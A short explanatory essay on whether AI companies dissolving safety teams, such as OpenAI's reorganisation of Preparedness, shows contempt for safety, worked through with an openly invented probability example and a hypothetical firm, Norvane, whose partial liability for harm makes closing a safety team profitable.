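Closing a safety team doesn't prove that executives don't care about safety. The Next Web criticised OpenAI's reorganisation of Preparedness, but also pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack when it had easier options, and had slowed its next model in August. Executives who felt contempt for safety would have had little reason to do either. The slowdown is stronger evidence of concern than any statement, because it delayed a product.

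A closure is still some evidence that a company doesn't take safety seriously. As an invented example, suppose half of AI developers take safety seriously, and that in any two years 30 per cent of the serious ones and 60 per cent of the others dissolve a safety team, since even careful managers reorganise. Among companies that have dissolved a team, two-thirds would then be ones that don't take safety seriously, up from half of all developers. If closures were independent of one another, three at the same company would raise that share to 89 per cent.

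OpenAI has closed three teams, but its closures probably weren't independent. One reorganisation often leads to another, and a company that sets up many teams has more to close. The true figure should therefore be well below 89 per cent, even on these assumptions.

Managers can also close a team harmfully without feeling contempt. In the invented case where Norvane bears only a third of the harm, its managers could sincerely regret the danger to hospitals, and the company would still gain $2 million by closing the team. Kinder managers might make the same decision, but making Norvane pay for all the harm would turn the gain into a $6 million loss.
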